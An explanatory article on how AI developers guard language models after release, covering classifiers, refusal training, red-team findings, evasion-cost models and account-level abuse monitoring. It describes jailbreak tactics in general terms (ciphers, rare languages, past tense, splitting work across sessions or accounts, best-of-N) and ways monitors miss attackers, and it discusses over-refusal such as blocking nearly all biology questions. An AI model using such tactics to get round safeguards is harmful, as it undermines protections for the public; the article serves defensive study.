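# Monitoring and Updating AI Systems After Release

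## What safeguards does an AI system have before and after release?

Monitoring and updating an AI system after release means watching how people use it, acting against those who misuse it, and changing the system when someone finds a weakness. This mainly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text to write answers, analysis and computer code. Knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher or a network administrator can also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, so before release, developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Some people get past the refusals anyway, and the developer then has to deal with them while the system is in use. Carmakers have long faced a similar problem, and they use recalls to repair defects in cars already on the road.

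How much a developer can do after release depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. Every request passes through the developer's system, so the developer can add checks there. Developers give up most of that control when they release an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it on their own computers.

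### The path of one request

Suppose a user who says she is a graduate student uploads a paper on a bat virus and asks a hosted model to explain what the virus's mutations do. She may be writing a literature review, or she may not be a student.

Ordinary software first looks up which models a user's account may use and whether anything in its history calls for caution. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an association of AI developers, lists identity verification, tiers of access and geographic restrictions among the tools for this step. The check can loosen the rules as well as tighten them. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page from the company that makes Claude, life-sciences organisations can apply for verification to use its most capable models for their own research. OpenAI's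 *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting of the company's GPT-6 Astra model for accounts that look risky, under which the model refuses a wider range of requests about hacking. An account's standing is about the quickest thing in the system to change, because suspending a user only requires editing a record. A verification programme takes longer to set up, because somebody has to examine the applications.

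The next safeguard is the input classifier, a separate model that labels text as allowed or harmful and is usually much smaller than the one that writes the answers. Many classifiers produce a score, and the service acts when the score passes a threshold chosen by the developer. On Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic runs classifiers on every request and on everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so the student's uploaded paper could trigger the classifier even if her question is harmless. The response depends on the subject. On Opus 5.5, a dual-use virology request (one that could serve legitimate or harmful ends) goes to the less capable Opus 5, and the user sees a notice. If a user tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, neither model answers.

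The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to build a classifier that detects harmful text. A developer can instruct a general-purpose language model to classify texts as harmful or harmless, which is easy to set up but takes a lot of computing to run on every message. Training a dedicated classifier takes more work at the start but less computing later. A probe takes the least computing to run. It is a very simple classifier that reads the main model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while working) instead of text. Developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of the main model.

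How fast a developer can change an input classifier depends on which part needs changing. A threshold is one number, and the instructions to a general-purpose model may be a few sentences, so either can be edited quickly, though testing the effect takes longer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026, the question "What is protein?" made Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, hand over to a weaker one. Within days the same question got a normal answer. Redrawing the whole boundary between allowed and blocked biology took several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result.

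Developers can change how a system responds to a flag without changing the classifier that raises it. When critics objected that Fable 5 was downgrading some requests about AI development without telling anyone, Anthropic kept downgrading the requests but told Fortune (2026) that it would make the switch visible that same week.

If nothing has diverted the student's question, it reaches the main model, which may still decline to answer. The model learns to refuse during training. Developers show it examples of requests it should turn down, then reward it for responses that human raters or another AI system prefer. The resulting tendency is spread across the model's weights rather than written as a rule, so it is slow to change. Training aimed at one kind of request can change how the model responds to others, and the Frontier Model Forum warns of over-refusal, where the correction goes too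 far and the model starts declining legitimate medical questions. The developer has to retrain the model, test it widely again, and then replace the version everyone is using.

A refusal by the model and a block by a classifier can look the same from the outside. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, the company's API reports both as a "refusal" and adds a field naming the classifier when one was responsible.

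An output classifier checks the model's answer as the model writes it. This is useful because an innocent-looking question can lead to a harmful answer, for instance when the user has hidden the real request in a cipher. The classifier can stop an answer partway through, in which case Anthropic charges the customer for the part that appeared before the block. Developers can adjust this classifier about as quickly as the one that checks inputs. If a model runs programs or uses other tools, these checks have to cover its actions too. For Astra, OpenAI uses classifiers that examine the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that appears unauthorised.

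Developers decide in advance what logs of conversations to keep, if any, and for how long. The Frontier Model Forum notes that logs let developers find patterns that live checks missed and learn what their classifiers fail to detect. Many users, however, would prefer that their conversations not be stored. Logging is technically easy to turn on, though promises to customers may rule it out, and it can't recover earlier conversations that weren't stored.

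Later review takes place after the system's answer has been sent, and it is limited to what was logged. Automated searches and human reviewers look for abuse and decide whether to close an account or, in severe cases, report the user to the police. At Microsoft, authorised employees judge flagged content from the Azure OpenAI Service when the automated system is not confident enough. Human review is slow and hard to scale, but reviewers can start looking for a new pattern the day they hear of it, in both old and new records.

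### Model-level and system-level safeguards

The main model's own refusal is the only step on this path that is a model-level safeguard, meaning protection that training has put into the weights. The account check, the classifiers, the log and the review are system-level safeguards, which sit around the model. Classifiers are trained models too, but they count as system-level because they are separate from the main model. A thief who copied the main model's weights would get its refusal training but not the classifiers.

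Some safeguards depend partly on the main model and partly on components outside it. A probe reads the main model's internal activations, but it is a separate component that a developer can remove or retrain without changing the main model's weights. Astra's stricter setting for risky accounts combines training with an outside control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, explains that training gave the model the ability to change which requests it refuses, while a flag on the account determines when it does so. OpenAI can flag an account immediately, but changing what the stricter setting covers requires retraining the model.

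Published classifications make the same distinction, with finer divisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts technical safeguards into methods for developing safer models, methods for monitoring and control during deployment, and tools for tracking AI models and their output in the wider world. The Frontier Model Forum has five classes. Two are model-level. Capability limitation tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by filtering the training data, and behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse. Detection and intervention, which includes classifiers and log analysis, is system-level, as is access control. The fifth class helps other people strengthen their defences, for example by improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and does not act on the student's request.

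Capability limitation filters knowledge out of a model's training data, so it does not appear as a separate step when the model handles a request. If the filtering worked, the model does not know the answer. Reversing or extending this safeguard after release is harder than adjusting refusals, because what a model knows comes from its main training. Unlike refusal training, it can also fail when a user pastes the missing knowledge into the conversation, because the model may then work with it.

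Readers of a test result need to know which safeguards were switched on. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of Astra on the main model alone, without the production classifiers, and notes that the tests measure only one layer. The results therefore don't show whether the classifiers work, or whether an ordinary user would have received an answer that the model gave in testing. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing parts both separately and together, because separate tests help locate a weakness and combined tests can expose faults in how the parts work together.

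### Jailbreaks, false alarms and misses

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a system into giving help that its safeguards are meant to withhold. Bengio and colleagues give examples such as writing the request in Morse code, asking in a language that was rare in the training data, and dividing a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Many current models resist most of the familiar versions, but people keep finding new ones.

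A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers. Developers worry about these most because a serious project needs many answers. In its threat model for biological weapons, OpenAI hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with problems at many steps, so it is less concerned about one response slipping past one layer of safeguards. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can keep getting that help, while one whose trick worked only once has to start again. The time and effort this takes is called the evasion cost.

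Classifiers make mistakes in both directions, and two rates describe them. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it fails to flag. Here are some invented counts for a classifier that reads 100,100 requests:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
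| Harmless requests | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The miss rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%, and the false positive rate is 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. Only 90 of the 1,090 flagged requests are harmful, so about eleven in every twelve flags are false positives. When harmful requests are this rare, most of the requests that even a good classifier flags will be harmless. A developer who banned every user after one flag would therefore mostly ban customers who had done nothing wrong.

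Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. A better classifier can improve both rates, but with any given classifier the developer has to trade one off against the other. Anthropic chose an extreme when it launched Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that most came from legitimate users, so that it could release the model for other work while it refined the classifier. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless content that it blocks anyway.

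The counts in the table are also harder to get in real use. The developer does not know the 10, because a harmful request that the classifier missed looks like ordinary traffic. Miss rates therefore come from tests in which somebody wrote the harmful requests, and they are reliable only to the extent that those requests resemble what attackers send. The row for harmless requests depends on what the developer decides the classifier should catch. Anthropic includes dual-use biology, so if our student's honest question about virus mutations goes to a weaker model, the company does not count that as a false positive, though she might well do so.

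### What release changes

Before release, the people trying to break an AI system are the developer's own staff, outside red teams (people brought in to get past the safeguards so that the developer can fix them) and perhaps some selected researchers. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers err on the side of caution by giving these testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have. After release, the public can use the system too. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week.

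Release can expose weaknesses that testing missed, simply because the system has many more conversations. If a weakness shows up in one conversation in ten million, testers who hold 100,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of encountering it. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, it would appear about ten times daily. This comparison is rough because good testers search for weaknesses on purpose, but so do attackers, who can keep searching for as long as the product is on the market.

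Attack methods also spread. The first person to find a jailbreak may spend weeks on it, but the next can copy it from a forum. An attacker can also divide a job among several sessions or accounts so that no single conversation looks bad, a tactic OpenAI includes in its threat model for hacking. Bengio and colleagues point out that many companies build their applications on the same few models, so a fault in one model can appear in every application built on it. A safeguard can therefore weaken after release even if nobody changes it.

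People use AI systems in ways that nobody tested, and pre-release tests cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. Some failures are easy to trigger. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got round a model's safety training. They also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real conversations. Some models can tell a test from real use, which makes a clean test record less reassuring. Harmless uses can also surprise a developer, as the question about protein did.

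One response is to release the system in stages. A developer can start with a small, closely monitored group, then admit verified customers and researchers, and finally the public, using what it learns at each stage to inform the next. This helps, but a small group of vetted users is, by design, unlike the public. Some weaknesses will appear only in general use, when other people's products already depend on the system. Bengio and colleagues observe that fixing a problem after deployment disrupts the operations that rely on the system.

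## Why do built-in safeguards make misuse costlier without ending it?

An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again. Refusal training and classifiers therefore slow attackers down, and they prevent harm when getting past them takes more time than an attacker is willing to spend. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) use this idea in a formula that estimates how much risk a guarded AI assistant adds. They consider novice attackers, who have little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

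### How delay reduces risk

Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected damage in a year, R, as follows:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts in a year, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. T is the time an attacker is willing to put in, which varies from person to person. Its probability density, f_T(t), describes how common each length of time t is. An attacker who puts in time t succeeds with probability p(t), and the integral averages that probability over all attackers.

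The success curve p(t) is p_none(t) with no AI assistant, p_pre(t) with an unguarded assistant, and p_post(t) with a guarded one. The uplift, U, is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant, or R_post − R_none. The paper's equation for R_none has a misprint, p_pre, which should be p_none. As printed, the equation would make U compare the guarded assistant with an unguarded one, and U could never be above zero.

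Safeguards enter through a second equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who would make Q requests a day to an unguarded assistant would need r/Q days to get r requests answered. Safeguards add E(r) days, the evasion cost, which is the total extra time needed to get past them for all r requests. The attacker therefore reaches the same chance of success E(r) days later. In the equation, safeguards move the success curve to the right but do not lower it, so an attacker with unlimited patience would succeed as often as before.

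In an example with invented numbers, a project needs 100 answers and an attacker can use 5 a day, so without safeguards it takes 20 days. If evasion takes half a day per answer, E(100) is 50 days and the project takes 70. For simplicity, the example assumes that attackers succeed if and only if they get all 100 answers. It also assumes that they give up at a constant rate, with a mean persistence of 30 days, so the share still working after t days is e^(−t/30), which is 51% at 20 days and 10% at 70. With ten attempts a year, the safeguards cut the expected number of successes from about five to about one.

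If the same project took 120 days without any AI, 2% of attackers would keep going long enough to finish it. Safeguards can't push the share below 2%, because attackers would stop using the guarded assistant if they found it slower than working alone.

The result depends on whether attackers pay the evasion cost for every answer or, as with a universal jailbreak, only once.

| Evasion cost | Length of project | Share who last long enough |
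|---|---:|---:|
| None | 20 days | 51% |
| One day, paid once | 21 days | 50% |
| 30 days, paid once | 50 days | 19% |
| Half a day for each answer | 70 days | 10% |

Attackers' persistence matters just as much. If they keep trying for 180 days on average instead of 30, a half-day delay per answer only reduces the share who finish from 89% to 68%. Safeguards mostly stop people who would have given up fairly soon anyway, and may hardly affect a determined group.

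### Where the numbers come from

Experts have to estimate a, D, p_none and how long attackers persist. Tests of the unguarded model help them estimate p_pre and Q. Only E(r) comes from testing the safeguards. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the project, and a red team then tries to get the guarded model to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer) and records how long the tester needed to get it.

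Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring their effect separately. When a tester does something that would lead to a ban, the developer lets them continue but adds time to their score. A second red team finds out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks for new accounts.

The calculation rests on six assumptions:

1. Novices can cause large-scale harm in this way only by spending at least two weeks on it. (The invented example ignores this minimum.)
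2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time success takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded assistant, and simply spend longer on them.
6. Attackers aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from extra ones.

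Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. For the sixth, the developer can set a high number of useful answers per day. The third is harder, because an attacker who publishes a jailbreak makes it easier for everyone who comes later to evade the safeguards.

They also call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs. It is more useful for comparing two sets of safeguards than for making absolute estimates, because a and D multiply every result equally and cancel out in a comparison. The comparison still depends on how long attackers persist, which is hard to find out because they hide what they are doing.

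Clymer and colleagues also warn that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. With the invented numbers, a project that needs four answers takes less than a day without safeguards and about three days with them. The share of attackers who finish falls from 97% to 91%.

### Measured evasion costs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI systems, measures how many hours an expert needs to get past a system's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares tests of biological misuse on two systems released six months apart. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the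 jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects, so its jailbreak times are not typical. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), AISI's Xander Davies gives times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that some systems answered certain malicious requests with no jailbreak at all. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work a company has put into its defences.

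In 2026, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. This took them six hours, according to the news story *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

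The pattern continued with the next model, GPT-5.6. According to security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety document for the model, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

The seven hours an expert needed is about one working day. In the invented example, a one-time delay of one day reduces the share of attackers who succeed only from 51% to 50%. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, though it gives no figure. If a novice needed 30 days, the share would fall to 19%. The measured hours show that safeguards have improved, but to estimate the level of risk, we also need to estimate how much slower novices are and whether they can copy somebody else's jailbreak.

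OpenAI uses a different measure, the share of attacks that fail. In its tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, an attacker would need about twelve attempts on average to get one answer from Astra and two or three to get one from Sol. But real attackers learn from their failures, so OpenAI also runs automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it withstands every attack within a set number of attempts. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too. Neither test included the classifiers.

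### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of a system it designed to make universal jailbreaks harder to find. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which content to allow and which to block. The chemistry rules, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote examples of allowed and forbidden questions and answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, added attacks written by another model, and used the results to train an input classifier and an output classifier. To cover a new danger, they can edit the rules and generate new training data.

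They then invited 405 people to attack a prototype. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. An estimated 183 took an active part, spending about 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

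The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for normal use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that had smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects, and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The refusal rate for ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. The 4,720 hours of human attacks tested the prototype rather than this version, so the study does not show that a classifier with few false alarms can withstand thousands of hours of determined attack.

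The tests suggest that classifiers add a lot of protection beyond refusal training. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, 16% worked on a model with no safeguards and 14% on a model trained to refuse. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Even the rate without safeguards was low, probably because attackers had altered their questions so much that the answers were often no longer harmful.

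Sharma and colleagues also considered how partial protection affects a long project. Their most successful attacker got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a project needs ten detailed answers and the steps are independent, the chance of getting them all is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This is the strictest version of the calculation, because partial answers may also help. It also treats a refused answer as lost, whereas Clymer and colleagues treat it as a delay, which is more realistic for attackers who can keep trying.

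In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in the two-classifier design and built a successor. Some answers look harmless without the question, so they replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together. This was harder to get past but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce the compute, they split the check into two stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a better one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because its flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

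In the final version, the first check is a probe that adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system combines their scores. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

In the tests of each version, a "high-risk" weakness was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

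| Version | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts by testers | Refusals in real traffic | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers found four attacks on the first version that got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk weakness, after 30 hours, but no attack that worked on all eight questions.

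The fall in cost is large and easy to verify. The gain in security over the first version is less certain, because the estimate rests on a single high-risk weakness found in 198,000 attempts. At the first version's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 such weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert testers outside the paid testing programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools, although nobody in the programme found an attack that got it to answer every question.

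Evading safeguards can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two kinds of jailbreak on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions, and its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. For a novice who can't recognise a wrong answer, this drop in accuracy may matter more than the lost hours, but the uplift model includes only time. The drop varies between jailbreaks, though, and AISI's experts found attacks that preserved most of a model's accuracy.

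### Why some misuse remains

Attackers adapt to whatever defence they meet. In the 2025 test, one group got past the system through a fault in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers, although it had appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The output classifier correctly flagged answers, but the system continued to show up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) afterwards.

Attackers can also copy each other, which makes the average time needed for evasion misleading. Suppose that in the invented example half the attackers use a published jailbreak that takes them no time, and the other half spend the full 50 days. The average is 25 days, and if every attacker spent that long, 22% would last long enough to finish. The actual share is 31%, because nearly all the successes come from attackers who used the published jailbreak.

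An attacker can also choose a different AI system. If one company's safeguards take days to evade but those on an equally useful system take ten minutes, the attacker needs only ten minutes. AISI points out that developing a system with any given level of ability gets cheaper over time, which makes it harder to ensure that every such system is well guarded. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading systems are still worthwhile because they delay dangerous abilities from becoming cheap and widely available. Governments and other defenders can use the delay to prepare.

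Many harmful projects consist largely of ordinary work. Somebody planning an attack on a company's network may need help with programming, translation and reading technical manuals, and each of these requests can be innocent. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can't detect a plan split across several. Splitting up the work also violates the uplift model's assumption that attackers make the same requests they would make to an unguarded assistant. OpenAI says it has made Astra's safeguards better at using context from earlier conversations, which should help when the requests come from the same account.

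Even the full text of a request may not show whether the sender means harm. If an attacker and the graduate student send the same question, a classifier that receives only the text has to treat them alike. AISI suggests that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to defend for this reason. Software security is harder because the people who fix weaknesses need to know how attackers exploit them.

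A developer can always block more requests, but doing so also turns away more honest users. Sharma and colleagues' prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused almost half of all ordinary traffic. Even their more practical version refused harmless chemistry questions noticeably more often than its average refusal rate suggests. On a service with 100 million requests a day, a refusal rate of just 0.05% means 50,000 refusals, and many of them may fall on the same chemists and biologists. Anthropic accepted a much greater burden on honest users when it blocked nearly all biology questions at the launch of Fable 5.

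Better training can reduce unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals at the same time. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and also refuses fewer harmless ones. But when a researcher and an attacker send the same request, the developer can treat them differently only by using other information, such as who they are or what else they have asked.

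## How does abuse monitoring find misuse?

Abuse monitoring covers a user's history as well as single requests, so it can help distinguish between two people who ask the same question. Suppose a stranger asks the same question about virus mutations as the graduate student. The student has spent three months summarising papers for a thesis, while the stranger has sent forty rewordings of a request that the model refused and then asked how to buy laboratory equipment without attracting attention. Anyone who read both histories would know to investigate the stranger's account.

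A history of requests can also reveal harm that no single request shows. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. One click looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking interest in their adverts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works.

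### From a flag to a ban

Monitoring usually begins with the classifiers that already check requests and answers. When a classifier flags a request, the flag can block the request and also count against the account that sent it. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older page about the company's enforcement team, describes tracking each user's violations and setting thresholds that trigger automatic action or a review.

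Counting flags does not help with the click farm, because no single click deserves a flag. Sumers and colleagues therefore had a language model summarise each interaction in a few hundred tokens, including what the user wanted and what resulted. The model then read hundreds of these summaries from one user and wrote a report on the overall pattern, citing typical interactions. It also rated how harmful the pattern was, so that human reviewers knew which reports to read. The model was given descriptions of known harms and instructed to flag anything else that was clearly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not in its instructions.

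Human raters judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. The team also measured how well the final reports identified misuse, but did not publish those results.

Investigators also need to find out which accounts belong to the same attacker, since banning only one of six accounts achieves little. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, suggest looking for shared payment details, devices, login tokens and IP addresses. A shared IP address is weaker evidence than a shared payment card, because a university may send thousands of students' traffic through a few addresses, while few strangers share a card. Identity checks reduce the problem because each extra account then requires another identity.

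When a report suggests a violation, Anthropic's reviewers read the interactions it cites and a random sample of the others. The random sample helps them catch reports based on a few unusual examples. Reviewers may also find an innocent explanation, such as a security firm hired to attack its client's network. Their decisions can then help improve the detectors.

The response to misuse depends on how serious the harm is and how strong the evidence is. A developer can warn the user, ban the account, or remove a single ability. Anthropic, for instance, built an option to disable Claude's computer-use tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. For severe threats, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers decide in advance when to alert government agencies. It also suggests sharing information about threats, with enough detail to help defenders but not enough to guide attackers. Warning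 other companies is useful because a banned attacker can sign up with a competitor.

A wrongful ban harms an honest user more than a wrongful refusal does. A researcher may lose months of saved work, and a small company may lose the model its product depends on. An attacker with a spare account loses very little. This is a good reason to start with a warning or a limited restriction when the evidence is unclear, and to let people appeal to someone who can review the evidence again.

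### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose misuse is much rarer than in the earlier table of invented counts, and only 10 of a service's 10 million conversations are malicious. The service's classifier detects 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 conversations, of which 9 or 10 would be malicious. At five minutes per flag, one reviewer working full time would need about five months to read them all.

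A higher detection rate would hardly help, because a classifier that caught every malicious conversation would find at most one more. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false alarms. A second check can also remove many false alarms. If it dismissed 99% of them and kept 95% of the true cases, reviewers would receive about 109 flags, including 9 true cases.

Nobody outside the companies knows how realistic the figure of 10 malicious conversations is. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), a study of harmful projects that attackers split into innocent-looking questions, notes that estimating how common such projects are would require private logs from real services.

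### Judging accounts instead of requests

A developer can also wait for more evidence about each account. Suppose that every user sends 60 requests, and that the classifier flags each request independently with probability q. The chance that an account collects at least two flags is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^60 − 60q(1 − q)^59

In this example, a poor classifier flags only 5% of a malicious user's requests and 0.1% of an honest user's. A rule that singles out accounts with two or more flags still catches 81% of malicious users and only 0.17% of honest ones.

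| Flags needed | Malicious users caught | Honest users caught | Honest users caught per million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 95% | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| Two | 81% | 0.17% | 1,700 |
| Three | 58% | 0.003% | 33 |

Among one million honest users and 10 malicious ones, the two-flag rule would list about 1,700 users, 8 of them malicious. That is a reasonable list for further checks, but a developer who banned everyone on it would ban about 200 honest users for each malicious one.

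But real flags are not independent. A classifier that wrongly flags one virology question as an attack will probably wrongly flag the next, and our student asks many such questions. Suppose the 0.1% is an average across honest users. One in a hundred works in a sensitive field and has 5% of requests flagged, while the rest have 0.05% flagged. The two-flag rule then catches 0.85% of honest users, five times as many as before. It catches 81% of the specialists, the same share as for attackers.

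The same clustering can protect attackers. If half of them use a jailbreak that the classifier never detects, and the classifier flags 10% of the other half's requests, it still flags 5% of attackers' requests on average. But the rule now catches 49% of attackers instead of 81%.

Using several accounts weakens the rule further. An attacker who divides the 60 requests equally among six accounts has a 42% chance of triggering the rule, and would then usually lose only one account. With 30 accounts the chance falls to 7%, and with 60 it is zero, because no account sends two requests. If the developer can link the accounts and add up their flags, the chance returns to 81%. But mistaken links can trigger the rule against honest users. If the developer treats 100 honest users at one university as a single person, their combined 6,000 requests have a 98% chance of producing at least two flags.

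Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a more sophisticated way of using a user's history. They kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and asked a language model to judge them together. They measured how often a detector ranked a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing would score 50%. A large model, Llama-3-70B, scored 71% when it judged single prompts and 86% when it judged each user's prompts together. A smaller model that they had trained for the task improved only from 76% to 79%. All the detectors did worse when attackers mixed their harmful requests with many ordinary ones.

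Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, starts from lists of the components that known attacks require, such as a fake login page for stealing passwords. After each session, a language model checks the answers and marks which components the user has obtained. Magnet keeps these marks across sessions and flags the account once the user has enough components of any one attack. On 336 test scenarios, Magnet found 75% of attacks, and about 95% of its flags were correct. A detector that judged each session separately found only 44.6% of attacks, with 96.2% of its flags correct.

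Those are good results on a test set with many attacks in it. If half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged between 3% and 4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a service with a million honest accounts would get more than 30,000 false alarms. Magnet also relies on experts to list attacks in advance, whereas the open-ended summaries can pick up something new. Both Magnet and the detectors that Brown and colleagues tested assume that an attacker uses only one account.

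### Can monitoring make up for weak refusals?

Monitoring needs to catch an attacker only once, so it may work even if each check is weak. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, bases its defence on this idea. It uses Claude 2 and GPT-4 as its standard of robustness and assumes users will be able to jailbreak the model.

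To prevent biological attacks, the essay proposes removing sensitive biology from the main model's training data and offering a separate model that has this knowledge. To use the separate model, customers would have to show identification, such as a passport, and pay perhaps five times the usual price, partly to fund the monitoring. Several different classifiers would check each exchange, some of them seeing only the question, only the answer or a paraphrase, so that one trick would be less likely to get past them all. Experts would then read the most suspicious requests, perhaps 0.1% or 1% of the total. Anyone they caught working on a weapon or attempting a jailbreak would be permanently banned, and those working on a weapon would also be referred to the FBI.

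In the essay's example, experts can read 0.1% of requests, and the classifiers select a malicious request for review only 5% of the time. An attacker who needs 100 requests has a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of escaping notice, so the experts catch 99.4% of such attackers before they finish. One flag is enough because an expert examines it before anyone loses an account.

The argument depends on attackers needing many requests. Redwood Research assumes that a biological attack would take hundreds or even thousands, but it also considers attackers who need only 1 to 30 very good answers. The chance of catching an attacker falls to 79% with 30 requests and to 40% with 10. Redwood Research doubts that so few answers would help much with a biological weapon, but it admits that its argument may depend on this.

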